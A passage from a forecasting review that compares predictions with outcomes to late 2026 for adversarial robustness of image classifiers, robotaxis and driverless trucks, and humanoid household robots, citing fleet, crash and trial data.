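where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however much anyone spends.

The formula was useful in the short run. It showed that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size scored almost one point higher with the same amount of training computation.

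The team predicted that robust accuracy would eventually level off near 90%, which was also roughly its estimate of human performance. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record classifier needed. That much computation would take 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

The exact number is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating over almost nine powers of ten from one family of networks on one small dataset, on the assumption that training methods stay the same. It is better evidence that the present method is a very inefficient way to reach human performance than that nobody will find a more efficient one.

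### Pictures that also fool people

To check whether the predicted ceiling came from a flaw in the formula, the team examined the 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures that their best classifier got wrong under attack. Three members labeled the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 also labeled the attacked versions.

People also mislabeled many of these pictures, and their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. If they had labeled all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole attacked set would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures "invalid", meaning the original label no longer fitted what the picture showed. In some of these, no object was clearly visible. In 39% of them, most people made the same mistake as the classifier, because the attack had produced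 something that looked like it belonged to the wrong category.

This seems to contradict the idea that adversarial changes are too small to notice, probably because these attacks targeted a classifier that was already robust. Faint noise is enough to fool an ordinary network, but a network trained to ignore it is harder to fool without changing what the picture appears to show. At 32 × 32 pixels, a limit of 8/255 sometimes allows this, so the benchmark becomes less fair as classifiers improve.

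Three people from the research team are a very small sample, and assuming they would have made no mistakes on the other 7,371 pictures overstates their accuracy. The attacks were designed to fool the classifier, so the study doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool people.

Even if the ceiling is real, it doesn't explain why progress has been slow, because the forecast for 2022 was 70.4%, far below 90%. When the team removed the invalid pictures, the classifier's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rose from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between them stayed at about 17 points.

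### Is robustness harder, or did people stop working on it?

One explanation for the slow progress is that robustness is intrinsically harder than the skills the other three benchmarks test. A model that solves 95% of contest problems scores 95%, even if most of those problems could be reworded to make it fail. In a robustness test, a classifier gets no credit for a picture if any one of a huge number of possible changes fools it. Improving average performance doesn't necessarily help much with the worst case.

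The same weakness appears outside image classification. *Beyond the Board*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attempt to defend KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated the cycle nine times. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, but a new adversary won 42% of its games against the final version, even though KataGo was playing at a strongly superhuman level. FAR.AI had argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that all contemporary machine-learning systems, including the most advanced, are vulnerable to such attacks.

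The other explanation, which has some merit, is that researchers and money moved to language models. Training the smallest of Meta's original Llama language models, released in 2023, took more than twenty times as much computation as training the record robust classifier, and the largest language models took far more. A government laboratory set a record partly by choosing a better balance between network size and data, which somebody would probably have done sooner in a field with more money. Few customers would pay for a classifier of tiny pictures, however robust.

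But the timing doesn't fit very well. The rush into language models began in earnest after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by then the robustness record had not improved for more than a year. More money might not have achieved much with existing methods either. If the scaling law is roughly right, the classifier would gain about two points, on average, for each tenfold increase in computation. Using as much computation as GPT-4's training is thought to have required, about 10,000 times more, might have added eight points or somewhat more. That would easily have met the 2022 forecast, but would still have left the classifier well short of human performance.

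The difficulty of the problem therefore seems to explain most of the gap, especially the miss in 2022, better than neglect does. Neglect may explain more of the slow progress since 2024, when fewer people were looking for better training methods, which would have helped more than larger budgets.

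## Robotaxis and driverless trucks

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, arrived late despite heavy investment. General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before giving up in December 2024. Executives announced their plans publicly, often specifying a number of cars, rides or cities, so their misses are unusually easy to measure.

### Six promises

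| Who and when | Promise | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service | 2021 | No such service; Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous fleets will provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | September 2021 | Human drivers still provide the great majority |
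| Waymo, March 2018 | "Up to 20,000" Jaguars for its driverless service in two years of production | About 2022 | More than 3,600 cars of all makes |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | About 1,300 |
| Baidu, November 2021 | Service in 65 cities by 2025 | End of 2025 | 30 cities, some only for testing |
| Cruise, 2022 | $1 billion of revenue in 2025 | End of 2025 | Closed before the year began |

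All six promises are unmet. Musk's was slightly less implausible than it sounds, because he was counting ordinary Teslas that a software update was supposed to turn into robotaxis. Tesla had built more than a million cars by the end of 2020, but none of them could carry passengers without a driver. Waymo said "up to" 20,000, which is technically a ceiling, but it presented the figure as a plan and said how many trips the cars would provide.

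*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, counts none of them as fulfilled, even late. His count relies on a strict definition of self-driving that many people in the industry would reject.

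### Fleets and rides in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is well ahead of its American rivals. It provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week and serves 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch. Waymo doesn't publish a breakdown of its fleet, but Bloomberg's estimates for each city, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars.

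The Tesla estimate comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public data with reports from volunteers. Kothari cites the estimate in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The main sources for the Chinese companies are Baidu's third-quarter results (2026) and Pony AI's stock-exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

| Company | Vehicles | Where | Rides a week | Safety monitor aboard |
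|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | More than 3,600 (September 2026) | 15 US markets | More than 500,000, paid | No |
| Tesla | More than 1,300 (December 2026) | Mostly Texas and Florida | — | On some rides |
| Zoox | — | Parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco | Rides still free in January 2026 | No |
| Baidu | Hundreds in China (April 2026) | 30 cities worldwide, including test sites | 250,000 in its best week of autumn 2025 | No, in its main services |
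| Pony.ai | 2,768 (September 2026) | Large Chinese cities; trials in Europe | — | No, in its main services |
| WeRide | About 1,000 (January 2026) | China and the Gulf | — | Varies by city |

Dashes mark figures that are missing or not comparable. The city counts are not fully comparable because Baidu's 30 cities include London and Hong Kong, where it is still testing.

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla's total distance without a monitor rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by September 3. In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous"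 miles, but Kothari notes that this may include supervised driving. By comparison, Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter with nobody at the wheel.

Official registers can make a fleet look larger than it is, because a registered car is permitted to operate but may still be parked in a lot. In November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Two weeks later, Robotaxi Tracker counted about 1,300 vehicles in Tesla's whole fleet, fewer than Tesla had registered in Texas alone.

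### Waymo's fleet against its 2018 plan

When Waymo announced the 20,000 Jaguars, it said they could provide about a million trips in a typical day, or 50 per car. The shortfall since then has two parts:

- Cars: 3,600 ÷ 20,000 = 18% of the plan.
- Trips per car: 500,000 rides a week is about 71,000 a day, or 20 per car, which is 40% of the plan.
- Total trips: 18% × 40% ≈ 7% of the plan.

Waymo announced the 500,000 figure some months before Bloomberg estimated the fleet, so 20 trips per car is probably too low. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026. Bloomberg put the combined San Francisco and Los Angeles fleets at more than 2,100 cars at that time. That gives at most about 24 trips per car a day, still less than half the plan.

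Waymo's fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to about 2.4 times that size by September 2026, doubling roughly every 13 months. At that rate it would reach 20,000 cars in spring 2029, about seven years late. In May 2018 Waymo also agreed to buy up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, and at the same rate its fleet would not reach the combined 82,000 until 2031. These dates depend heavily on the growth rate, which could rise as Waymo's newer vehicles enter service or fall if regulators restrict the company again.

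### How a robotaxi drives, and who helps it

Before opening in a city, Waymo uses human-driven cars to map its lanes, curbs, signs and signals in detail. During a ride, the car uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to find its position on that map and detect moving objects. Its software predicts what other road users will do, chooses a path, and steers and brakes, repeating this many times a second. Tesla relies on cameras and a single neural network trained on video of human driving. This approach should make it cheaper to add a new city if it proves reliable enough.

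When the software can't determine how to proceed, for example because a road seems to be closed, it sends a request to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a route. This is called remote assistance, and the car still does the steering and braking, whereas in teleoperation the remote worker would do both.

Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists customer-service agents and gig workers, as well as the remote assistants, among the people who keep the cars running. Waymo pays the gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

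California's regulator publishes some data on remote assistance. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops for Waymo in the state between July and September 2026, or about 4 per 100 rides and one per 200 miles. The count may leave out requests that a worker answers before the car has to stop.

### What slows expansion

**New cities.** Waymo announced in November 2025 that it was coming to Tampa and opened there in September 2026, along with Denver and San Diego (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo first maps a new city, then tests its cars there with specialists aboard, then offers rides to a limited group. It plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Waymo expands faster in markets it already serves, and in one week of October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five of them (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly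 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

A robotaxi fleet that drives millions of miles a month will encounter strange situations every day, even though any one of them is rare. In November 2025, Brooks had a long pallet delivered to his house on a steep San Francisco street. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past the truck on the side where the load was sticking out, and each time he walked toward the car to make it back up. A human driver would have understood within seconds that the truck wasn't going to move and turned around.

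Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and returned at the end of July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market, according to the Bulgarian news report *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (Сега, 2026). California's motor-vehicle department called the repeated entries into construction zones an immediate threat to public safety.

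**Remote assistance.** On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, as drivers there are supposed to, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many arrived together that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer blocked junctions, and Waymo eventually paused the service.

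A rough calculation shows why the remote team couldn't keep up. The stops Hubbard reports average about 1,760 a day across California, for a larger fleet than Waymo had in 2025. If just a quarter of the dark signals had prompted a request, one city would have produced a day's statewide load in an afternoon and evening. Waymo said afterwards that it would send its cars information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. That should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake that also damaged the phone network could be worse.

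Baidu had a comparable failure in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, when more than 100 of its cars stopped in the streets. One passenger said that the car's emergency button kept disconnecting and that reaching customer service took more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report. Robotaxis in a fleet can all fail at the same time because they share software, data links and support staff, whereas a taxi driver's mistake usually affects one car.

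**Permits.** China stopped issuing new licenses for driverless cars after the Wuhan failure, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Baidu's competitors couldn't add cars or enter new cities either, though their existing services kept running. The authorities lifted the freeze in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and Baidu returned to parts of Wuhan in August. American rules vary by state, which is one reason most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida.

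A robotaxi company saves on drivers' pay, but it has to buy cars and sensors, train the software and employ support staff. Nearly 48% of the miles that Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger aboard, up from 41% in the second. Hubbard suggests that possible reasons include a fleet that grew faster than demand and preparation for new areas. The empty miles also add to the cost of remote assistance, which rises with miles driven. Pony.ai still lost money in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue from passenger fares had grown almost fivefold in a year.

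### Crashes

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do on the same streets. The main peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). It found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

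The researchers work for Waymo, but their method addresses several obvious objections. They used human crash rates from the same areas and adjusted for where in each city the cars drove. They also focused on outcomes such as injuries and airbag deployments, because human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo has to.

Waymo's robotaxis have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 3.8 for human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates. Waymo's overall collision rate in California was 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure counts any contact, however minor. Comparing it with the human rate for injury crashes would wrongly suggest that the robotaxis are more dangerous.

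That last figure comes from Waymo's more recent data, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 and have not been peer reviewed. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The advantage has not shrunk as the fleet has grown. But Waymo has still driven too few miles to conclude much about deaths alone, since Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles and average drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo covered.

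Insurance prices at a company other than Waymo offer some support. Pony.ai says insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too. The robotaxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open with officials about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding in December 2024.

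### Does a car with remote assistance count as driverless?

Brooks argues that in 2018 a "self-driving car" meant one that went wherever it was told with no further human input. Waymo and Zoox rely on remote workers whom the car can call when it gets stuck, and he thinks calling their cars driverless redefines the promise after the fact. He also says that removing the driver was meant to remove the driver's cost, and that every remote worker brings some of it back.

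Supporters of the robotaxi companies reply that a remote assistant isn't driving, because the car has to handle every urgent decision alone, such as braking for a child who runs into the road. Since its 2021 edition, the engineering standard that defines level 4 automation (in which a car needs no human driver within a set area and conditions) has also allowed remote assistance and treated remote driving separately. Brooks could object that most of the promises were made before 2021, but the idea was already public by January 2017, when Nissan announced a plan for remote workers to guide its stuck driverless cars.

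The California figures favor the companies. Brooks wrote that remote help is "believed to be every few miles of driving", but the reported stops are about 200 miles apart. Even if every stop happened with a passenger aboard, at least 96% of rides would have finished without a stop. If each stop takes a worker three minutes and the cars average 15 miles an hour, Waymo's California fleet would need about 90 hours of help a day for about 24,000 hours of driving. The real team must be much larger, because it has to answer quickly at busy times and handle requests that don't stop the car, but it would still be a small fraction of the number of drivers the fleet would otherwise need.

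The driverless taxi itself is therefore best classed as "met late". Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. If "high-volume" in Ford's promise meant tens of thousands of rides a week, Waymo had passed that level by May 2024, nearly two and a half years after Ford's deadline, with about 50,000. But the power cut shows that the fleet still needs people to run, so a promise of taxis with no human labor behind them would remain unmet.

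The same question affects Brooks's own forecasts. On January 1, 2018, he published dates before which he thought various things would not happen:

- a driverless taxi service with fixed pick-up points in a major US city: no earlier than 2021
- such services in 10 major US cities: no earlier than 2025
- such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: no earlier than 2028
- a driverless taxi that goes anywhere within part of a major city: no earlier than 2032

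If services with remote assistance count, the first two forecasts were very good, and much better than anything the executives said, but the fourth was about eight years too pessimistic. Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", but doesn't accept that it is driverless, and adds that it is more selective than a human driver about where it stops. On his strict definition, none of the four forecasts has been proved wrong. However, a "no earlier than" forecast is also correct if the event never happens, so being right in this way proves less than naming the right year.

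In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed the rule for the 50-city forecast to allow services with remote assistance, and declared it correct a year and a half early. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo has instead tripled its number of markets, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50. The count also depends on how a city is defined, because the Phoenix market alone includes Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale, which are themselves among the 100 biggest cities. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

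### Driverless trucks

In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than people by 2027. The forecast was about feasibility, not adoption, and 2027 has not yet arrived.

In an early demonstration in October 2016, a self-driving truck from Otto, which Uber had just bought, carried beer 120 miles along a Colorado highway while its driver sat in the back of the cab. TuSimple ran a truck with nobody aboard for 80 miles in Arizona in December 2021, then wound down its American business two years later.

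Regular commercial service began in spring 2025, when Aurora, a Pittsburgh self-driving company, started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although Aurora said the observer would not drive. Later that year it added a roughly 600-mile route between Fort Worth and El Paso. Kodiak, another American company, has delivered driverless trucks that carry sand on private roads in the West Texas oil fields.

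In China, Pony.ai earned $18 million from trucks in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than from robotaxis, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* Most of that came from hauling freight, so it is weak evidence of driverless operation. According to the company's filing, its fully driverless light trucks are only now approaching their first customer deployments.

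Highways have no pedestrians or junctions, but a loaded truck at highway speed needs well over 500 feet to stop, so its sensors have to identify a stopped car or a line of cones from much farther away than on city streets. Waymo's problems with construction zones suggest that this is still hard even for the most experienced robotaxi company. A driverless truck also has nobody on board to inspect the load or put out warning triangles after a breakdown. Federal rules require the triangles, so Aurora had to ask for an exemption to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

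A system that drives between depots on a few sunny routes does only part of a truck driver's job, and nobody has yet shown that it does that part more cheaply than a human driver. By the end of 2027, the milestone is more likely to be met in part, on long highway routes in good weather, than in full.

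## Household and general-purpose robots

Unlike a robotaxi, a household robot has to pick things up, open doors and wipe surfaces. The only household robots that have sold in large numbers do a single job, such as vacuuming. Since 2021 several companies have promised general-purpose robots that could do many chores. Most of these are humanoids, with arms, a head and usually legs, because homes and factories are laid out for human bodies.

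### What the companies promised and delivered

Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in August 2021 and said that a prototype would probably be ready the following year. Tesla showed one in September 2022. Musk's targets for making and selling it have been much less accurate.

| Promise made | Target | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Start producing the first version | 2023 | Unmet |
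| July 2024 | "High production for other companies" | 2026 | No deliveries; now planned for late 2027 |
| January 2025 | Build several thousand robots | End of 2025 | Almost certainly unmet; Tesla has published no count |
| January 2026 | Sell to the public | End of 2027 | Not due, but Musk now expects to supply only companies by then |

Musk said "hopefully" about the first two, so they are weaker promises than the million robotaxis he expected "for sure".

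In October 2026 Tesla began making Optimus on a high-volume line in Fremont, California. Musk expects the first deliveries to outside companies around the end of 2027, once engineers have solved problems with the hands, the AI and parts that wear out (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla hasn't said how many robots it has built (Infobae, 2026, *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus*). The first ones will practice tasks to gather training data before they do any productive work in Tesla's factories, so Tesla does not yet claim that Optimus does housework.

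1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, is closer to selling a humanoid for the home. Its robot, NEO, is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In an April press release, 1X (2026) said that it had sold its entire first year of production, over 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch in October 2025, but an order requires only a refundable $200 deposit, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The first robots from the factory went to 1X's own laboratory and internal home tests. The company promised to start delivering to American customers in 2026, but as of November it appears not to have published how many it has delivered.

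1X's NEO robot will do only basic chores by itself for its first owners, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. In 1X's videos, NEO carries a mug to the kitchen, waters a plant and puts dishes away. 1X advertises teleoperation as a feature for unfamiliar tasks. The owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot and sees the home through cameras in its head.

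In an early press test, a person remotely controlled NEO throughout. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. These times reflect the limits of the robot's body and remote controls, so better AI would help only if it could move the robot more skillfully than a human operator can.

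Figure, another California company, said in February 2025 that it would begin testing robots in homes that year. It published its first large set of results in September 2026, from 30 homes near San Francisco, and reported that its robots had completed 56% of the trials. The trials involved no sales, and Figure measured the results itself. It may have run earlier tests in private, so it is unclear whether it kept its promise.

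### Humanoids outside the home

Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). He put the number actually working in the low thousands and said that most of the others had gone to entertainment. Laboratories also buy humanoids for research. No public count separates out the robots that do housework, but there must be very few if NEO was still at the pre-order stage in October 2026.

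Even in warehouses, sales are modest. Agility Robotics has the longest commercial record of any humanoid maker, but in the first half of 2026 it sold no robots and had revenue of $174,362. It has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer is a related party and the robots won't ship until 2027.

Humanoids have done best at repetitive jobs in one place. During a ten-month pilot at BMW's South Carolina factory in 2025, Figure's previous model moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one part every 50 seconds. BMW put up extra safety barriers for the pilot. In May 2026 Figure's robots sorted 12,732 parcels in a ten-hour contest against a person, who sorted 12,924, according to CzechCrunch's *Rozjel už čtyři miliardové firmy*. The robots continued for another 90 hours after the contest. Some viewers of the live video suspected teleoperation,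 which Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, denied.

Brooks cites the chief executive of another humanoid company, who expects humanoids to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes, 650 times the number of humanoids installed worldwide for all purposes in 2025.

### How a robot control model works

Most of the new robots run on a *vision-language-action model*. Developers start with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures because it was trained on images and text from the web. They then train it further to produce motor commands. They hope the robot will not need separate training on what a plate looks like or where people usually keep dirty dishes.

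The movement itself comes mainly from demonstrations. A person controls the robot's arms remotely while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands. If o is what the cameras and joint sensors record, g the instruction and a the short sequence of movements that the operator made next, training adjusts the model's settings to maximize the average of

log π(a | o, g),

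where π is the probability that the model gives to those movements. In other words, the model learns to predict what the operator would do.

A well-documented example is π0.5, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe in detail. They work at Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that makes control models for other firms' robots. The model works in two stages. Given an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", it first writes the next small step in words, such as "pick up the plate". It then chooses movements for that step. If s is the step, the probability of the two together is

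π(s | o, g) × π(a | o, s).

The movements depend on the small step and no longer on the overall instruction, so the model can learn from more kinds of data. Pictures from the web can help it choose a sensible step even though they contain no robot movements, and recordings from a different robot can teach it to grasp a plate.

π0.5 produces a movement by refining random numbers, in ten passes, into a smooth sequence of target positions for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. The robot receives these targets 50 times a second and has no separate system for detecting collisions. Figure's *Helix* describes a similar split between a slower model, which interprets the scene and instruction, and a fast one, which sends commands 200 times a second.

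A model that learns by imitation also copies bad demonstrations. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a successor from April 2026 trained on recordings labeled with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The labels let developers train on clumsy or failed attempts and still ask for fast, high-quality movements when the robot is working. A second model generates an image of how the scene should look after the next step, which can show details that words leave out, such as how to grip a fridge handle.

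### Why training data is scarce

Developers of language models could start with text already on the internet, but nobody had made a comparable record of arm movements and grip forces, so robot companies have to collect their own. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, equivalent to ten weeks of full-time work by one person. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including the web, laboratory robots and robot arms fixed in place.

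Tesla collects driving data from millions of customers' cars, but it has no such fleet of Optimus robots, as Musk acknowledges in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks instead. If 10,000 robots each practiced for ten hours a day, in one day they would produce 250 times as much data as Physical Intelligence had from its mobile robots in homes. But they would encounter much less variety in a Tesla building than in a hundred families' kitchens.

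Figure is trying to train its robots directly on human behavior. In *Project Go-Big*, it announced that it would use video filmed from a person's point of view and that it had partnered with Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes. According to *Introducing Index*, Figure also tried to buy data, but vendors couldn't supply enough at the quality and variety it needed, and it released an app to collect data from the public. 1X uses its teleoperation sessions as training data. This partly explains why it sells a robot that can do so little alone, since the robot needs data from its first customers' homes to become useful.

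### Touch, contact and long chores

Cameras can locate a glass but don't show how hard the fingers are squeezing it, and the hand often blocks the view at the moment of contact. The robots in the π0.5 experiments had no touch sensors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes new touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms, and NEO's hands can also sense touch and control their force. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judges that this hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Musk says Optimus's fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they can't heal.

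Simulation could replace some of the missing data, and it works well for balance. Figure trained its robot's balance system entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments in parallel. Engineers know the exact weight and length of a leg's rigid parts. A damp towel is harder to simulate because the way it folds depends on its weave, how wet it is and where the fingers pinch it. A simulator that gets the friction slightly wrong can teach a grip that fails on a real towel. Physical Intelligence's researchers, in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, argue that simulated data alone cannot prepare a model for physical environments. This helps explain how a humanoid can be ready to win a 5-kilometer race while the laundry and LEGO milestones remain unmet.

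Long chores are also hard because each step is another chance to fail. If a chore has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the robot can't recover from a failure, the whole chore succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a robot finishes a ten-step chore 60% of the time and a 20-step chore 36% of the time. If a typical task had ten steps, Figure's 56% would correspond to about 94% per step. Finishing 99% of such tasks would require about 99.9% per step, so the failure rate per step would have to fall from nearly 6% to about 0.1%.

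Learning by imitation makes this worse, because a small slip can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to slip again. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the chore's length. Physical Intelligence notes, in an account of its work with partners, that even a slightly misplaced corner can spoil the final fold when a robot folds laundry.

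The ability to recover from mistakes is very valuable because a robot that notices a dropped sock and picks it up again loses only a few seconds. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a version of its model that improves through its own practice as well as from demonstrations, and in March 2026 the company added a memory for tasks longer than ten minutes.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

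Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had wheels and two arms with simple two-finger grippers. They put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Each task had ten trials, and most tasks took two to five minutes. The researchers report consistent success, but they gave partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%.

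To test whether training in more homes helped, the same team trained versions of the model on equal amounts of data recorded in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Average performance in mock kitchens and bedrooms generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 did about as well as one that had also trained in the test rooms.

That is good evidence that training in a variety of homes helps. It also suggests that after about 100 homes, unfamiliar surroundings were no longer the main cause of failure, at least on these four fairly simple tasks. Beyond that point, better grasping might help more than additional homes.

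With π0.7, Physical Intelligence reported progress on unfamiliar tasks as well as unfamiliar rooms. A two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with 80% success although nobody had collected folding data for it, according to The Decoder's *physical intelligence shows robot model with llm like generalization flaws included*. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with the same robot. An early test with an air fryer had a success rate of only 5%, which rose to 95% after the researchers spent half an hour rewording the instructions, as one of them says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. The model could evidently do the task, but few owners would spend half an hour finding instructions that work.

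Figure's September 2026 trial had the strictest scoring of these tests, because a robot had to complete the whole task to succeed. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where they had never trained, although they had practiced the same tasks elsewhere. They completed 56% of trials. A version trained the same way but without Figure's large dataset of human behavior completed 9%. This comparison is more informative than the 56% alone, which depends on how hard the chosen homes and tasks were.

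The best figure for how much human help these robots need comes from a business. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry-folding robot from Weave Robotics worked autonomously 92% of the time at a commercial cleaner's. Remote workers would be needed for about five minutes of every hour. By the rough estimate given earlier for Waymo in California, a robotaxi needs help for less than half a percent of its driving time. The laundry robot needs about 20 times as much, even though it stays at one table and does one kind of work.

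In the BEHAVIOR challenge, which Stanford researchers organize, teams compete on identical chores. The 2025 edition had 50 long household tasks, all in simulation, and supplied 10,000 teleoperated demonstrations. The winning team adapted π0.5 and earned 26% of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Simulators model contact imperfectly, so this score doesn't translate directly into performance in a real kitchen. But the teams did not choose the tasks, and such a low score is a reason for caution about tests that companies design for themselves.

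No independent group appears to have published a 2026 trial in ordinary homes that reports success rates, speeds and the number of human interventions, although a company whose robot performed well would have good reason to invite one.

### Will robot hands stay far behind human hands?

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (March 2025), Brooks forecast that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories.

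Brooks argues that developers are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch, and the skin of one hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors. In an experiment he described in a September 2025 essay, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match, despite good eyesight and decades of practice. A video of someone's hands records none of what those receptors detect. Brooks also argues, with less certainty, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

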